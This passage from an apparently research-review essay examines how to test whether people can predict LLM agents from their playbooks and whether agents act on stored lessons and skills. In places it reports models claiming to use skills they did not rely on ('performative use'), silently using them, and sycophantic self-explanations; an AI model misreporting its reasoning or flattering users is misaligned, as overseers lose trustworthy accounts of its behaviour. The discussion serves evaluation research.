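Some studies of agents trained by reinforcement learning are also useful models for these tests. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), participants studied a summary of an agent's policy and then predicted its actions in nine situations that the summary left out. The instructions in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) ask for the agent's next move "according to the explanation". With that wording, a person could answer correctly from the text even if the agent then did something else.

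A test of guidance would start with tasks that the agent did not learn from. The researcher stops each task just before an important decision and lists a few possible actions. She runs the agent from that point several times, because the same model can act differently on the same input. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive. The correct prediction is the action the agent takes most often, even if that action is a mistake.

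Next, she randomly divides the participants into two groups. Everyone sees the same tasks, but only one group reads the guidance. In Hong and Roth's design, the same people predict before and after reading. That requires fewer participants, but it gives them a second chance to think about each question. With separate groups, the people who haven't read the guidance show how accurately people can predict using common sense alone.

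The following numbers are invented. Sixty bank employees each predict what a payments agent will do in 20 situations, and 30 of the employees have read its playbook. The agent does what the playbook advises in 15 of the situations but not in the other five.

| Invented results | Have not read the playbook | Have read it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent follows the playbook (15 situations) | 76% correct | 92% correct |
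| Agent departs from it (5 situations) | 60% correct | 40% correct |
| All 20 situations | 72% correct | 79% correct |

Overall, reading the playbook raises accuracy by seven points. The normalised gain is 0.07 / 0.28, or 25%, which would put this playbook well within the range that Mayne and colleagues found for explanations. But in the five situations where the agent departs from its playbook, readers do worse than those who haven't read it, because they trust the text. If those situations include payments sent without confirmation, the playbook has made its readers worse at predicting the errors that a compliance officer most needs to catch.

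The overall score also depends on how common departures are in the test. If the agent departed from the playbook in half of the situations, the readers would score 66% and the other group 68%, so reading would appear to do slight harm. A researcher should therefore report the two kinds of situation separately and include enough departures to measure scores on them.

She could ask the same participants to rate the playbook's clarity, but the timing would affect the ratings. In a user study for *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants rated the summaries they had used after learning how accurately they had answered questions about the agents. Such feedback makes ratings better informed, but an officer who reads and approves a playbook has no feedback at that point, so ratings given before feedback are closer to the officer's.

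### Whether people get better at the task

Several groups have tested whether people can use what a machine has learned. In *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020), a program used reinforcement learning to find near-optimal decision-making strategies. A second program, AI-Interpret, turned each strategy into a logical formula, which the researchers turned into a flowchart for people to follow. The flowcharts improved people's planning and decisions more than ordinary performance feedback did.

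The flowcharts put the formula's conditions into ordinary language. A later paper, *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021), reports that people understood this language easily. It also describes AI-Interpret as an imitation method that works from demonstrations of the strategy. The flowchart may therefore differ from the original strategy in some situations. These differences may not matter to someone who wants to plan better, but they would matter to someone using the flowchart to predict what the program will do.

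Wang, Si and colleagues tested guidance closer to written lessons in *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (2024). Their LLM-Symbolic Programs are decision trees whose steps are written instructions for a language model. The trees sorted pictures of creatures from the video game *Palworld* by species. People with no background in machine-learning research then tried to sort the pictures themselves using a tree. They were right 90.36% of the time, compared with 72.74% for people using ProtoTree, whose rules are patches of images instead of words.

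Each task had three to five species, so random guessing would be right about 28% of the time. The raters did far better with either method, and the written rules seem to have been easier to use than the patches. Wang and colleagues don't report how many raters took part. They also don't describe a group that saw the pictures without rules, so we can't tell how much of the 90% came from the written rules.

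The scores also don't show whether people could predict the program's mistakes, because Wang and colleagues marked people's answers against the correct species. The best program was right 95.67% of the time, so someone who knew the species would have predicted its answers almost perfectly. Only the few pictures that the program got wrong could show whether a person understood the program or just knew the species.

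A lesson can also be true without being very useful to people. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a system that writes and tests hypotheses about data. One hypothesis is that deceptive hotel reviews contain more words such as "very" and "extremely" than truthful ones. A reader can understand this and still not know how many such words should make her suspicious of a review. To find out whether the hypothesis helps, researchers would have to ask people to judge reviews with and without it.

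### A model that teaches its user

A person puzzled by a playbook entry may want to ask questions about it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should actively help people understand them through conversation. The model would keep track of what the user knows and what confuses her, and adapt its explanations to that. For example, it might tell the compliance officer that she and the agent take "confirm" to mean different things. The paper argues for this approach with hypothetical examples and does not test it on users.

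The teacher may be wrong about how the agent behaves, or may tell users what they want to hear. *From Plausible to Actionable* lists this second tendency, called sycophancy, among the reasons to doubt models' explanations of themselves. If an officer clearly hopes that the agent always confirms recipients, the teacher might say that it does even when it doesn't. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach relies on a cooperative model and could miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. They think methods that examine a model's internal workings may be better for high-stakes uses.

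The model that teaches the officer about the agent shouldn't also grade her understanding. If it taught her something false and then quizzed her on it, she would get full marks for repeating the mistake. The test should compare her predictions with what the agent does, like the test above, but add a third group who talk to the model instead of reading the playbook alone.

Such a test would be harder to run than one with a fixed text, because conversations vary and the user's replies help determine what the model explains next. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop" and warn that it makes controlled comparisons very difficult. They suggest using language models in place of people for some of the work, but Hong and Roth's figure of 60% agreement is a reason for caution.

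A conversation is also hard for colleagues to review together. Kim and colleagues suggest the model could write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. The compliance officer would then have to check that summary against the agent's behaviour too.

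## Whether the agent acts on what the guidance says

A person can fully understand a playbook and still predict the agent's behavior badly, because the agent may not act on it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the text and checking whether the agent's behavior changes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran many of these tests on ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, a system in which several agents share one memory. They used ten language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and seven models from the Qwen3 family) and nine environments, ranging from exam questions to household tasks and online shopping. They didn't run every combination, because they mostly kept each system in the settings its developers had chosen.

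### How to damage a lesson

One example comes from an ExpeL agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The table shows one of the agent's lessons, slightly shortened, and what the agent reads after each change to the lesson.

| Change to the lessons | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| None | When encountering conflicting or ambiguous results, look up the exact name or title. |
| Empty | Only the line that introduces the lessons, with nothing after it |
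| Corrupt | When encountering conflicting CORRUPTED_561 ambiguous results, look up the exact name or CORRUPTED_842. ERROR_INFO |
| Irrelevant | Literature contains various genres and styles. |
| Filler | Rows of dots, dollar signs, hash signs and asterisks |

In a further condition they removed the whole section, including the introductory line.

They made similar changes to the successful trajectories that some of these agents also read. In the same example, the trajectory shows an agent searching for two men in turn and correctly answering which of them died first. Empty deletes the trajectory but keeps the line that introduces it. Shuffle puts the steps in random order, so the example opens with the verdict that the answer is correct and ends with a search. Irrelevant replaces the trajectory with one from an unrelated task.

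Zhao, Wang and colleagues mostly judged the effect of each change by the agent's success rate.

### Trajectories matter more than lessons

With GPT-4o in ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, removing the trajectories lowered success on most tasks, and emptying them or replacing them with irrelevant ones lowered it about as much. Damaging or removing the lessons usually made little difference. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in ExpeL with six Qwen3 models of different sizes. The larger models completed more tasks but didn't depend on the lessons more than the smaller ones did.

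The results for G-Memory with the largest Qwen3 model give an idea of the scale. These are for the 134 test tasks in ALFWorld:

| What the agents read | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything intact | 78.4% | 105 |
| Lessons replaced with symbols | 77.6% | 104 |
| Trajectories from the agents' own runs emptied | 71.6% | 96 |
| Reference trajectories replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% | 64 |

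A loss of 41 tasks is far more than chance would produce. The loss of nine tasks is less certain. It is a drop of seven percentage points, and the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap that arises by luck alone) is about five points if we treat the two runs as independent.

The comparison is also uneven, because the trajectories were damaged more severely than the lessons. In the Wikipedia example, the irrelevant trajectory starts with a question about where Clara Novello's father was born, but the agent then searches for two mathematicians and answers "yes". An agent that imitated this would do badly, whereas a remark about literary genres gives it nothing to imitate. A fairer test would compare a trajectory of bad searches with a lesson that recommends bad searches. Trajectories also show an agent how to write a valid action, which it may need for any task.

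The Corrupt change has the opposite weakness. A person can still read the corrupted lesson above as advice to look up the exact name, so an agent could keep following it and score the same as before. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also describe harsher versions, which reverse a causal claim or replace a verb, but their worked example only inserts markers.

### When lessons are all the agent has

In these three systems the agents read both lessons and trajectories, so the trajectories might overshadow the lessons. ReasoningBank stores only lessons. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested it on 584 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The tasks covered a shop, a content-management system, a forum and a map service.

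With Gemini-2.5-Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four sites. But corrupting them, or replacing them with symbols or irrelevant remarks, barely lowered success and sometimes raised it slightly. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

This is odd even for an agent that ignores its lessons. Such an agent should do as well with symbols as with no lessons at all, but here it did about as well as with real lessons. The symbols worked like a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient that helps a patient anyway. *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026), a study of models that process video, gives a formula for the share of a memory's benefit that a substitute recovers:

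ρ = (S_substitute − S_none) / (S_real − S_none)

Each S is a score. A ρ of 0 means the substitute is no better than no memory, and a ρ of 1 means it is as good as the real memory. In the ReasoningBank experiment, ρ for the symbols was close to 1.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent may benefit from superficial features such as the presence of a block of text. For example, a heading that labels the text as useful experience might prompt the agent to plan more carefully. Chance could also explain some of the pattern. With 106 to 187 tasks per site, the standard error of each success rate can be as high as four or five percentage points, which is enough to hide a modest effect. It is also hard to tell how much the agent varied from run to run, because the listed settings conflict: a temperature of 0.7 adds randomness to the model's choice of words, but greedy decoding removes it.

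Other studies have looked for a placebo effect of this kind and mostly not found one. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave coding agents a passage about dumplings, sunny weather and a cat on a sofa in place of verified experience from earlier tasks. Three models solved between 0.7 and 3.4 percentage points fewer problems than with no memory, and all three differences could be due to chance. So the passage produced none of the gains that real experience had, although it wasn't the same length as the real text.

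*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tests whether memories about the user, such as the user's political identity, change which news outlets an agent cites. The placebo was a memory about a houseplant. Across six models, it produced no detectable change in any of five measures of citation, while memories with political content did shift citations. Two individual models seemed to react to the houseplant memory, but with 30 comparisons (six models on five measures), one or two would be expected to pass the usual threshold for significance by chance alone.

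*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) has the cleanest design. Its agents work on tasks so long that the program periodically clears their input, and they have to continue from notes they saved in files. The researchers stopped each run at the first clearing and continued it from that point in three ways: with its notes intact, with blank notes, and with notes of similar length from another task in the same environment. Compared with intact notes, blank notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average, and notes from another task lowered it by 11.5. By the formula above, notes from another task recovered (14.1 − 11.5) / 14.1, or about 18%, of the benefit.

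The content of the notes clearly mattered to these agents, but they differed from an agent with a playbook in two ways. The researchers had trained them to use their memory files, so the models weren't frozen. The notes also recorded progress on the task at hand. Without such notes, an agent may have to repeat hours of work, but it can often manage without a tip about ambiguous search results.

### Why lessons might make little difference

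Zhao, Wang and colleagues propose three causes: the lessons are too vague or don't fit the task, the model gives them little weight, and the model can do many of the tasks without them.

To study the vagueness of lessons, they examined WebArena tasks that ReasoningBank agents completed without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three types. In *distraction*, the agent drifts from the user's goal towards something the lessons suggest. In *overreliance*, it assumes that a website works as the lessons describe instead of looking at the page. In *premature inference*, it jumps to a conclusion and skips a check. The table gives the lowest and highest share of each type across the four sites.

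| Model | Distraction | Overreliance | Premature inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19–45% | 27–33% | 23–50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62–79% | 8–13% | 13–29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61–87% | 0–11% | 7–39% |

These failures suggest that some lessons influence the agent and do harm, since a lesson can't distract an agent that ignores it. The table covers only tasks that went wrong when lessons were present. Without a count of the tasks that succeeded because of a lesson, we can't tell how often lessons changed the outcome.

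The published logs support this reading. In one, a shopper wants to know what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022, including shipping. The agent with lessons finds an order from October 2022. It recalls a lesson against opening an order's details when the total is visible, doesn't open them, and reports a refund of $2,126.32. The evaluation marks this as a failure. Without lessons, the agent opens a different order and reports $365.42, which is marked as a success.

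But another published log shows that the second order was placed in May 2023, so it can't have been cancelled in 2022. The evaluation seems to have accepted a wrong answer, and the agent with lessons may well have found the right order. A language model judges ReasoningBank's attempts, so similar mistakes could affect the table too. Whichever answer was right, the agent cited a lesson and followed it.

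In a second log, the user asked for the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent with lessons typed the words into the search box but, in the published steps, never submitted the search. It saw no Anker products, cited a lesson about what to do when search results are missing, and told the user there were no Anker chargers. The agent without lessons pressed Enter and found chargers from $8.99 to $59.99. The lesson was reasonable in itself, but it seems to have done harm here.

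To see how much weight the model gives to lessons, Zhao, Wang and colleagues used a method they call *integrated gradients*. They divided the ExpeL agent's input into four segments: the system instruction, the lessons, the trajectories from earlier tasks, and the record of the current attempt. They then scored each segment's influence on the model's output. Slightly simplified, the score is

score of a segment = average over its tokens i of Σ_j A_ij × |∂L/∂A_ij|

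The attention weight A_ij measures how strongly the model draws on input token i when it produces output token j. L is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns the output a lower probability. The term |∂L/∂A_ij| measures how much the loss would change if that attention weight changed slightly. An input token scores highly if the model attends to it and the output is sensitive to that attention. The formula sums over all output tokens, and the researchers combine the results across the model's layers.

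On ALFWorld with Qwen3-32B, the lessons scored low in every layer, whether intact, corrupted or irrelevant. The trajectories had moderate scores, and the record of the current attempt scored highest in the later layers.

These scores are weaker evidence than the interventions. Averaging over tokens tends to lower the score of a long list of lessons. Suppose a list has 500 tokens, and only the five in one relevant lesson affect the next action. If those five score 1 and the rest score 0, the list scores 0.01, even though that lesson may have decided what the agent did.

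The timing is also a problem, because Zhao, Wang and colleagues calculated the scores just before the agent's final action. A lesson about where to look for a pan would be useful at the start of a task. By the last step, the agent is already holding the pan, and the record of the current attempt contains everything it needs.

The attention formula takes too much memory to compute on long inputs, so they instead measured how sensitive the loss is to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Earlier work had found that the two measures correlate strongly. But both describe the effect of a tiny change, and deleting a lesson is a large one. Standard integrated gradients deals with this by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, whereas the formula above uses a single gradient.

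One of their own results suggests that the score doesn't track useful content very well. When they removed the lessons and left only the introductory line, the score for that segment rose in the early and middle layers.

The remaining explanation is that a model doesn't need experience for tasks it can already do. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested ExpeL with Qwen3-32B on 100 questions from each of two sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

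| What the agent read | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Everything intact | 62 | 48 |
| Lessons: Empty | 63 | 47 |
| Lessons: Corrupt | 64 | 44 |
| Lessons: Irrelevant | 65 | 45 |
| Lessons: Filler | 64 | 45 |
| Trajectories: Empty | 65 | 43 |
| Trajectories: Shuffle | 63 | 46 |
| Trajectories: Irrelevant | 63 | 47 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent did slightly better with every kind of damage. We shouldn't read anything into that. For 62 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is

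√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.049

or about five questions. Gains of one to three questions are well within chance, and a real loss of a few questions could easily go unnoticed. Damaging the trajectories had no clear effect either, so the asymmetry between trajectories and lessons disappears on these tasks.

The model's own knowledge may well be the reason, but these figures don't establish it. Each change damaged either the lessons or the trajectories and left the other intact. If either was enough by itself, the agent could have relied on whichever was intact. Running the model with neither would test whether its own knowledge was enough. A score near 62 would mean that it didn't need the experience.

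### The same score from different actions

If an agent answers 62 questions correctly with its lessons and 64 without them, the lessons may have changed only two answers, or they may have changed 40 by making 19 wrong answers right and 21 right answers wrong. A nearly unchanged success rate therefore doesn't show that the agent ignored the text.

Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, separate the two possibilities. They give a model the same problem with and without a skill, and calculate two numbers:

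reliance = 1 if the two answers differ, and 0 if they are the same

utility = 1 if only the answer with the skill is correct, −1 if only the answer without it is correct, and 0 otherwise

A success rate reflects only a skill's utility, not the agent's reliance on it. If a skill corrects ten answers out of 100 and makes ten others wrong, its average utility is zero but its average reliance is at least 0.2.

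After the model has committed to its answer, Hu and colleagues also ask whether it used the skill. This gives four possible results:

| | Says it used the skill | Doesn't say so |
|---|---|---|
| Skill changed the answer | Faithful use | Silent uptake |
| Skill didn't change the answer | Performative use | Correct rejection |

They tested twelve models on 300 logic problems, and six models on both these and 283 competition mathematics problems. Silent uptake and performative use were both widespread. A model's claims to have used a skill often stayed about the same while its measured reliance on the skill varied. Searching the model's reasoning for mentions of the skill didn't reveal which answers depended on it, and neither did asking another language model to judge. Reading logs is therefore probably an unreliable way to find out which lessons matter, and this applies to the two WebArena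 logs above in which the agent cites a lesson.

When Hu and colleagues swapped the procedure inside a skill but kept its name, the models' answers followed the procedure more reliably than the name. So the content affected the answers, at least on these problems.

Two runs with identical input can produce different answers, so a researcher measuring reliance has to know how often that happens before attributing a change in the answer to the skill. Reliance also covers only the final answer, so it can miss differences in the steps the agent took. A payments agent could confirm the recipient in one run, skip the check in another, and send the right amount to the right person both times.

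Two other studies found changes in how agents behaved while working on a task. *MedEvoEval* (2026), which tests simulated doctors, compared memories relevant to the patient with memories of mismatched cases from the same collection. After a correction for testing nine measures at once, only the number of examinations differed significantly, by 0.28. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) describes agents that work from a short digest of earlier events. When the researchers replaced part of the digest with invented, irrelevant information, the agents made 3 to 23 more lookups in each of the 20 runs, but took no more steps to carry out the task. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing other results, so it needs repeating. Even so, it shows how an agent can react strongly to a text in ways that a success rate would miss.

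### Right rules and wrong rules

A stronger test of whether an agent acts on its guidance is to give it wrong advice. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) did this in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, using 30 randomly chosen AppWorld tasks. GPT-5.5 first wrote pairs of skills. Each pair covered one kind of situation, with a correct rule in the "useful" skill and an incorrect rule in the "toxic" one. The researchers froze these skill libraries so the agent could not change them, then had Qwen3-Coder-Next attempt the same tasks under three conditions.

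| Skills supplied | Success rate | Approximate number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 7 |
| Useful | 40% | 12 |
| Toxic | 20% | 6 |

The toxic skills are a much better control than rows of symbols, because they look like real skills and cover the same topics. If the agent had benefited merely from having a skill in its input, it should have done about as well with either kind. Instead, it completed twice as many tasks with the useful skills as with the toxic ones.

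However, this comparison is based on few attempts. The gap between useful and toxic skills is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 12 points if we treat the two sets of attempts as independent, so chance could plausibly produce a gap that large. Wang and colleagues report that they could not estimate the uncertainty because they had no results for individual tasks or repeated runs.

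The agent completed only one task fewer with the toxic skills than with no skills, but this doesn't show that it resisted them. It failed about 23 of the 30 tasks without any skills, so a wrong rule could lower the success rate only on the other seven or so. The agent may have recognised the wrong rules and disregarded them, or it may have followed them on tasks it would have failed anyway. The success rate can't distinguish these possibilities, but a record of the agent's actions would.

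### Procedures and tips

The AppWorld skills contained procedural rules, while many of the lessons in ExpeL and ReasoningBank are general advice. This could explain why content seemed to matter in one experiment and not in the other. An agent can follow a procedure step by step, but advice like "refine the search" leaves most of the decision to the model, which probably refines its searches anyway.

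Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Demystifying Agent Skills*. They collected successful and failed trajectories, then gave the agent either cleaned-up versions of them or a skill that a model had condensed from them. They tested both on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The table shows success rates on one benchmark, Terminal-Bench-2, for two combinations of model and software.

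| What the agent had | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini CLI with Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier experience | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| Cleaned-up trajectories, five successes | 44.5% | 62.3% |
| Skill written from five successes | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| Skill written from five failures | 51.6% | 47.7% |

Here the condensed text did better than the trajectories, the opposite of what Zhao, Wang and colleagues found. The last two rows also serve as a rough placebo test, because both skills had the same format. One did 24 to 32 points better than the other, so the content must have made the difference.

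But on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Pro, the Gemini agent did better with trajectories than with skills in five of six comparisons. The skills also appear to come from earlier attempts at the same tasks the researchers tested them on, so they could be far more specific than a lesson that has to apply to unfamiliar tasks.

Jiang and colleagues also compared individual runs to see what the skills had changed. They attribute 65.7% of the cases with skills to what they call procedural anchoring, where a skill keeps the agent to a reliable sequence of steps, tools and checks. Only 4.5% involved a skill supplying a fact the agent lacked. People and models produced these percentages by reading logs, and such readings can be wrong. But the results are consistent with *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks, which found that a skill helps when it supplies a concrete procedure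 the agent would otherwise leave out.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* also includes cases where skills did harm because the agent put their templates ahead of the task instructions. Agents can evidently follow detailed text too closely. The compliance officer may find this easier to deal with than a tip the agent ignores, because she can at least see from the template what the agent is likely to do.

None of these studies compares the same advice written as a tip and as a procedure, with everything else held equal. A researcher could do this with the payments agent. One version of the playbook would contain only "Confirm the recipient before sending a payment." The other would contain the name of the lookup tool, the two fields to compare, and an instruction to stop if they differ. She could also add a harmless step to each version that no model would take by itself, such as putting the word "checked"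 in the payment's reference field. If the agent wrote "checked", the reason would almost certainly be the playbook and not the model's own habits. She could record how often this happened with each version, whether or not the payments succeeded.

### How much influence a memory should have

So far, an agent has counted as more faithful the more its guidance influences what it does. That is the right way to measure whether an agent uses its guidance, but an agent shouldn't act on every lesson it reads. The retrieval program may supply a lesson that doesn't apply, and a good agent would ignore it.

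Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCALIB*, grade models on whether they give each memory the right amount of influence. Their benchmark has 1,500 test questions about health, coding and general assistance. With each question, the model receives passages of memory that contain several separate statements, and each statement has a target level:

- Ignore: the statement should leave no trace in the answer.
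- Bound: it should provide limited support for part of the answer.
- Control: it should determine an important conclusion, constraint or recommendation.

A second language model reads the answer and decides which level each statement actually had. The levels count as 0, 1 and 2. *Over-use* (O) is the total number of levels by which statements exceed their targets, and *under-use* (U) is the total by which they fall short. The score for one answer is

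0.5^(O + U)

so a perfect answer scores 1, and each level of error halves the score.

Suppose a customer asks the payments agent to send £900. Its memory records that she likes jazz (Ignore), that her payments usually take a day (Bound), and that she has set a limit of £500 (Control). The agent mentions jazz in its reply, gives the right delivery time, and describes the limit as something she might want to consider. It has treated jazz as Bound instead of Ignore, so O is 1. It has also treated the limit as Bound instead of Control, so U is 1. The score is 0.5², or 0.25.

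The models that Cao and colleagues tested did rather badly:

| Model | Every statement at the right level | Some over-use | Some under-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.4% | 53.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 12.2% | 80.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.3% | 50.2% | 61.6% |

In MemCalib's main comparison, eight of the nine models over-used memory more often than they under-used it, with Qwen3-8B the exception. This seems to conflict with the finding that agents neglect their lessons, but the two studies used very different text. MemCalib's memories mostly contain facts and constraints that bear on one particular question, and a statement such as "the limit is £500" is easier to apply than a general strategy. The model also answers in a single reply instead of acting over many steps.

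The grading also can't show causation, because the second model checks the answer for traces of a statement, and the answer might have contained the same words without the memory. The grades seem to describe the answers accurately, since they agreed with a human annotator's on 96.7% of 150 sampled judgments (κ = 0.872).

Cao and colleagues use a causal measure elsewhere in the same work, for a training method that teaches models to use memory better. They take an answer the model has already written, remove some of the statements from its memory, and calculate how probable the model now finds each token of the same answer:

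d_t = log p(token t, with the full memory) − log p(token t, with the statements removed)

d_t is positive when the removed statements made the token more likely and negative when they made it less likely. It can reveal an influence too weak to change the answer, which neither a success rate nor Hu and colleagues' reliance would show. A researcher could apply it to a playbook by deleting one entry and recalculating the probability of each action in a recorded trajectory. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies that rent out models don't always provide. The compliance officer also couldn't tell from a shift in probability whether the agent would still confirm the recipient without the entry. To find out, she would have to delete the entry and run the agent again.

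## Whether the text means the same to the agent as to a person

If an agent behaves differently after someone deletes a lesson, its behavior depends on that lesson, but not necessarily on the meaning a person would take from it. Most people would treat "Confirm the recipient before sending a payment" and "Check who the money is going to before you transfer it" as the same advice. If an agent follows the first but not the second, it is reacting to wording that the compliance officer would consider irrelevant, and her reading of the playbook has missed something that affects what the agent does.

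To test whether the text means the same to the agent as to a person, a researcher can reword the agent's guidance without changing its meaning, and keep everything else fixed. The agent should then behave the same way, apart from the usual variation between runs on identical text. But an agent that ignores its guidance would also pass, so the researcher also needs to change the meaning and check that the behaviour changes with it.

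### Models that answered a different question

Webson and Pavlick (2021) ran the reverse test on earlier language models in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A proper prompt asked this directly. A misleading prompt asked something else, such as whether the first sentence was grammatical, and an irrelevant prompt put an unrelated remark between the two sentences.

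T0++, a model trained to follow many kinds of written instructions, scored 78% with a proper prompt and 78% with the grammar question. Every sentence in the set was grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have said yes each time and scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% when the prompt was a remark about English inflections instead of a question. Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person doing so well with that prompt.

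They also gave several models a few examples to learn from, and most learned as quickly with irrelevant prompts as with proper ones. Yet two of these models learned much more slowly when the permitted answers were "agree" and "disagree" than when they were "yes" and "no", although a person would treat the two pairs as near-synonyms.

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, then gave similar prompts to people. People also did well with irrelevant prompts, scoring 79% with the one about inflections, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. A model's success with an irrelevant prompt is therefore not evidence that it reads differently from a person.

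People responded to the misleading prompts differently from most of the models. People answered the question the prompt asked, while T0++ and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do the original task. GPT-4 was closer to people but erratic. For example, when a prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, GPT-4, unlike people, still judged whether one followed from the other.

Models have changed a great deal since then. For example, when Hu and colleagues swapped the procedure inside a skill, the newer models they tested mostly followed the new one. The early results are still a reason not to assume that a model has understood an instruction just because it does the task well.

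### Skills trained together with the weights

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, ran both kinds of test on agents that had learned from experience. Training adjusts these agents' weights while the system adds and revises their skills, so the weights and skills adapt to each other. Feng and colleagues call this *co-evolution*. Their test, CODA (Co-evolution Drift Audit), measures how such an agent copes when someone later edits its skills without retraining it.

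GPT-4o rewrote the skills in three ways. These examples come from an ALFWorld agent:

| Rewrite | Original skill | What the agent reads instead |
|---|---|---|
| Synonymous | Examine the item to ensure correct identification before moving it to the target location. | Verify the item's identity by examining it before relocating it to the designated spot. |
| Incomplete | Always heat the item using a microwave or stoveburner before placing it anywhere. | Place the item anywhere. |
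| Misleading | Ensure the item is cooled using the fridge before moving or placing it anywhere. | Move the item directly to any available container without cooling it first. |

A rewrite could also make the agent do worse by causing it to retrieve the wrong skills. To prevent this, Feng and colleagues ran retrieval once with the original text and recorded the skills selected for each task. They then replaced only the content of those skills, leaving titles, keywords and other retrieval fields unchanged.

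They measured the effect in two ways:

Drop = success rate with the original skills − success rate with the rewritten skills

retention = success rate with the rewritten skills / success rate with the original skills

If success falls from 50.3% to 39.4%, Drop is 10.9 percentage points and retention is 0.78. Retention makes it easier to compare weak and strong agents, because a ten-point loss is much worse for an agent that started at 20% than for one that started at 80%.

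The audit covered four training methods in six settings. WebShop is a simulated online shop, ScienceWorld has text-only science experiments, Mind2Web has tasks on websites, and AMC23 is a set of competition math problems. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Method and environment | Original | Synonymous | Incomplete | Misleading | No skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, ALFWorld | 88.8 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 74.5 |
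| SkillRL, WebShop | 52.4 | 51.5 | 47.4 | 51.7 | 45.9 |
| ReSkill, ScienceWorld | 50.3 | 39.4 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 34.2 |
| ReSkill, ALFWorld | 76.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| Evolving-RL, Mind2Web | 25.2 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 15.8 |
| ARISE, AMC23 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 |

Only the synonymous rewrites show an effect that a person reading the skills would miss. They lowered success by 0.9 to 12.6 points, which erased 14% to 93% of what the skills had added. Feng and colleagues emphasise the worst of the three rewrites in each setting, which lowered success by 5 to 13 points and erased 52% to 93% of the benefit. That worst case includes skills that GPT-4o made incomplete or wrong on purpose, and an agent that follows its skills should do worse with those.

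The effect of rewording skills varies widely, and some losses are large. With ReSkill on ALFWorld, the agent did hardly better with reworded skills than with none, even though a person comparing the original and reworded versions would have found the same advice in both.

In ScienceWorld, rewriting the skills with synonyms lowered the agent's score by 10.9 points, while making them misleading lowered it by only 2.6. A person who understood the skills would lose more points with the misleading version, so this agent did badly on both the paraphrase test and the reverse test.

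Feng and colleagues also found that the synonymous rewrite changed the outcome of 13% to 23% of tasks across the six settings, compared with 6% to 8% when a run was repeated with identical skills. On WebShop, success fell by only 0.9 points after the rewrite, but about 17% of the 500 tasks switched between success and failure, compared with about 8% for a repeat. This is the audit's most consistent evidence that wording affects these agents.

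### One set of synonyms

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence, because Feng and colleagues used one fixed set of rewrites and one training run per setting. Their repeated evaluations measure how much the agent varies from run to run, but not whether different synonyms would have had the same effect. This matters most for the two ReSkill agents, which had only seven and eight skills, so a single unlucky phrase could affect many tasks.

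The ScienceWorld agent's results from earlier in its training suggest that something like this may have happened. Feng and colleagues gave each earlier version of the agent the same final set of skills, so only the weights differ between rows. The last row differs slightly from the table above because these results come from a separate set of evaluations.

| Training step | Original | Synonymous | Misleading | No skills |
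|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 28.5 | 13.3 | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| 120 | 36.3 | 37.9 | 41.8 | 36.8 |
| 180 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 49.4 | 32.6 |
| 240 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 32.3 | 32.1 |
| 300 | 50.3 | 40.1 | 46.2 | 33.9 |

The synonyms reduced success by two points at step 180, but at step 240 they reduced it to almost nothing, far below what the agent managed with no skills. A general difficulty with unfamiliar wording would probably not vary this much between steps. Some particular phrase may have triggered a harmful habit at only some stages of training, but only testing the seven skills one at a time could confirm that.

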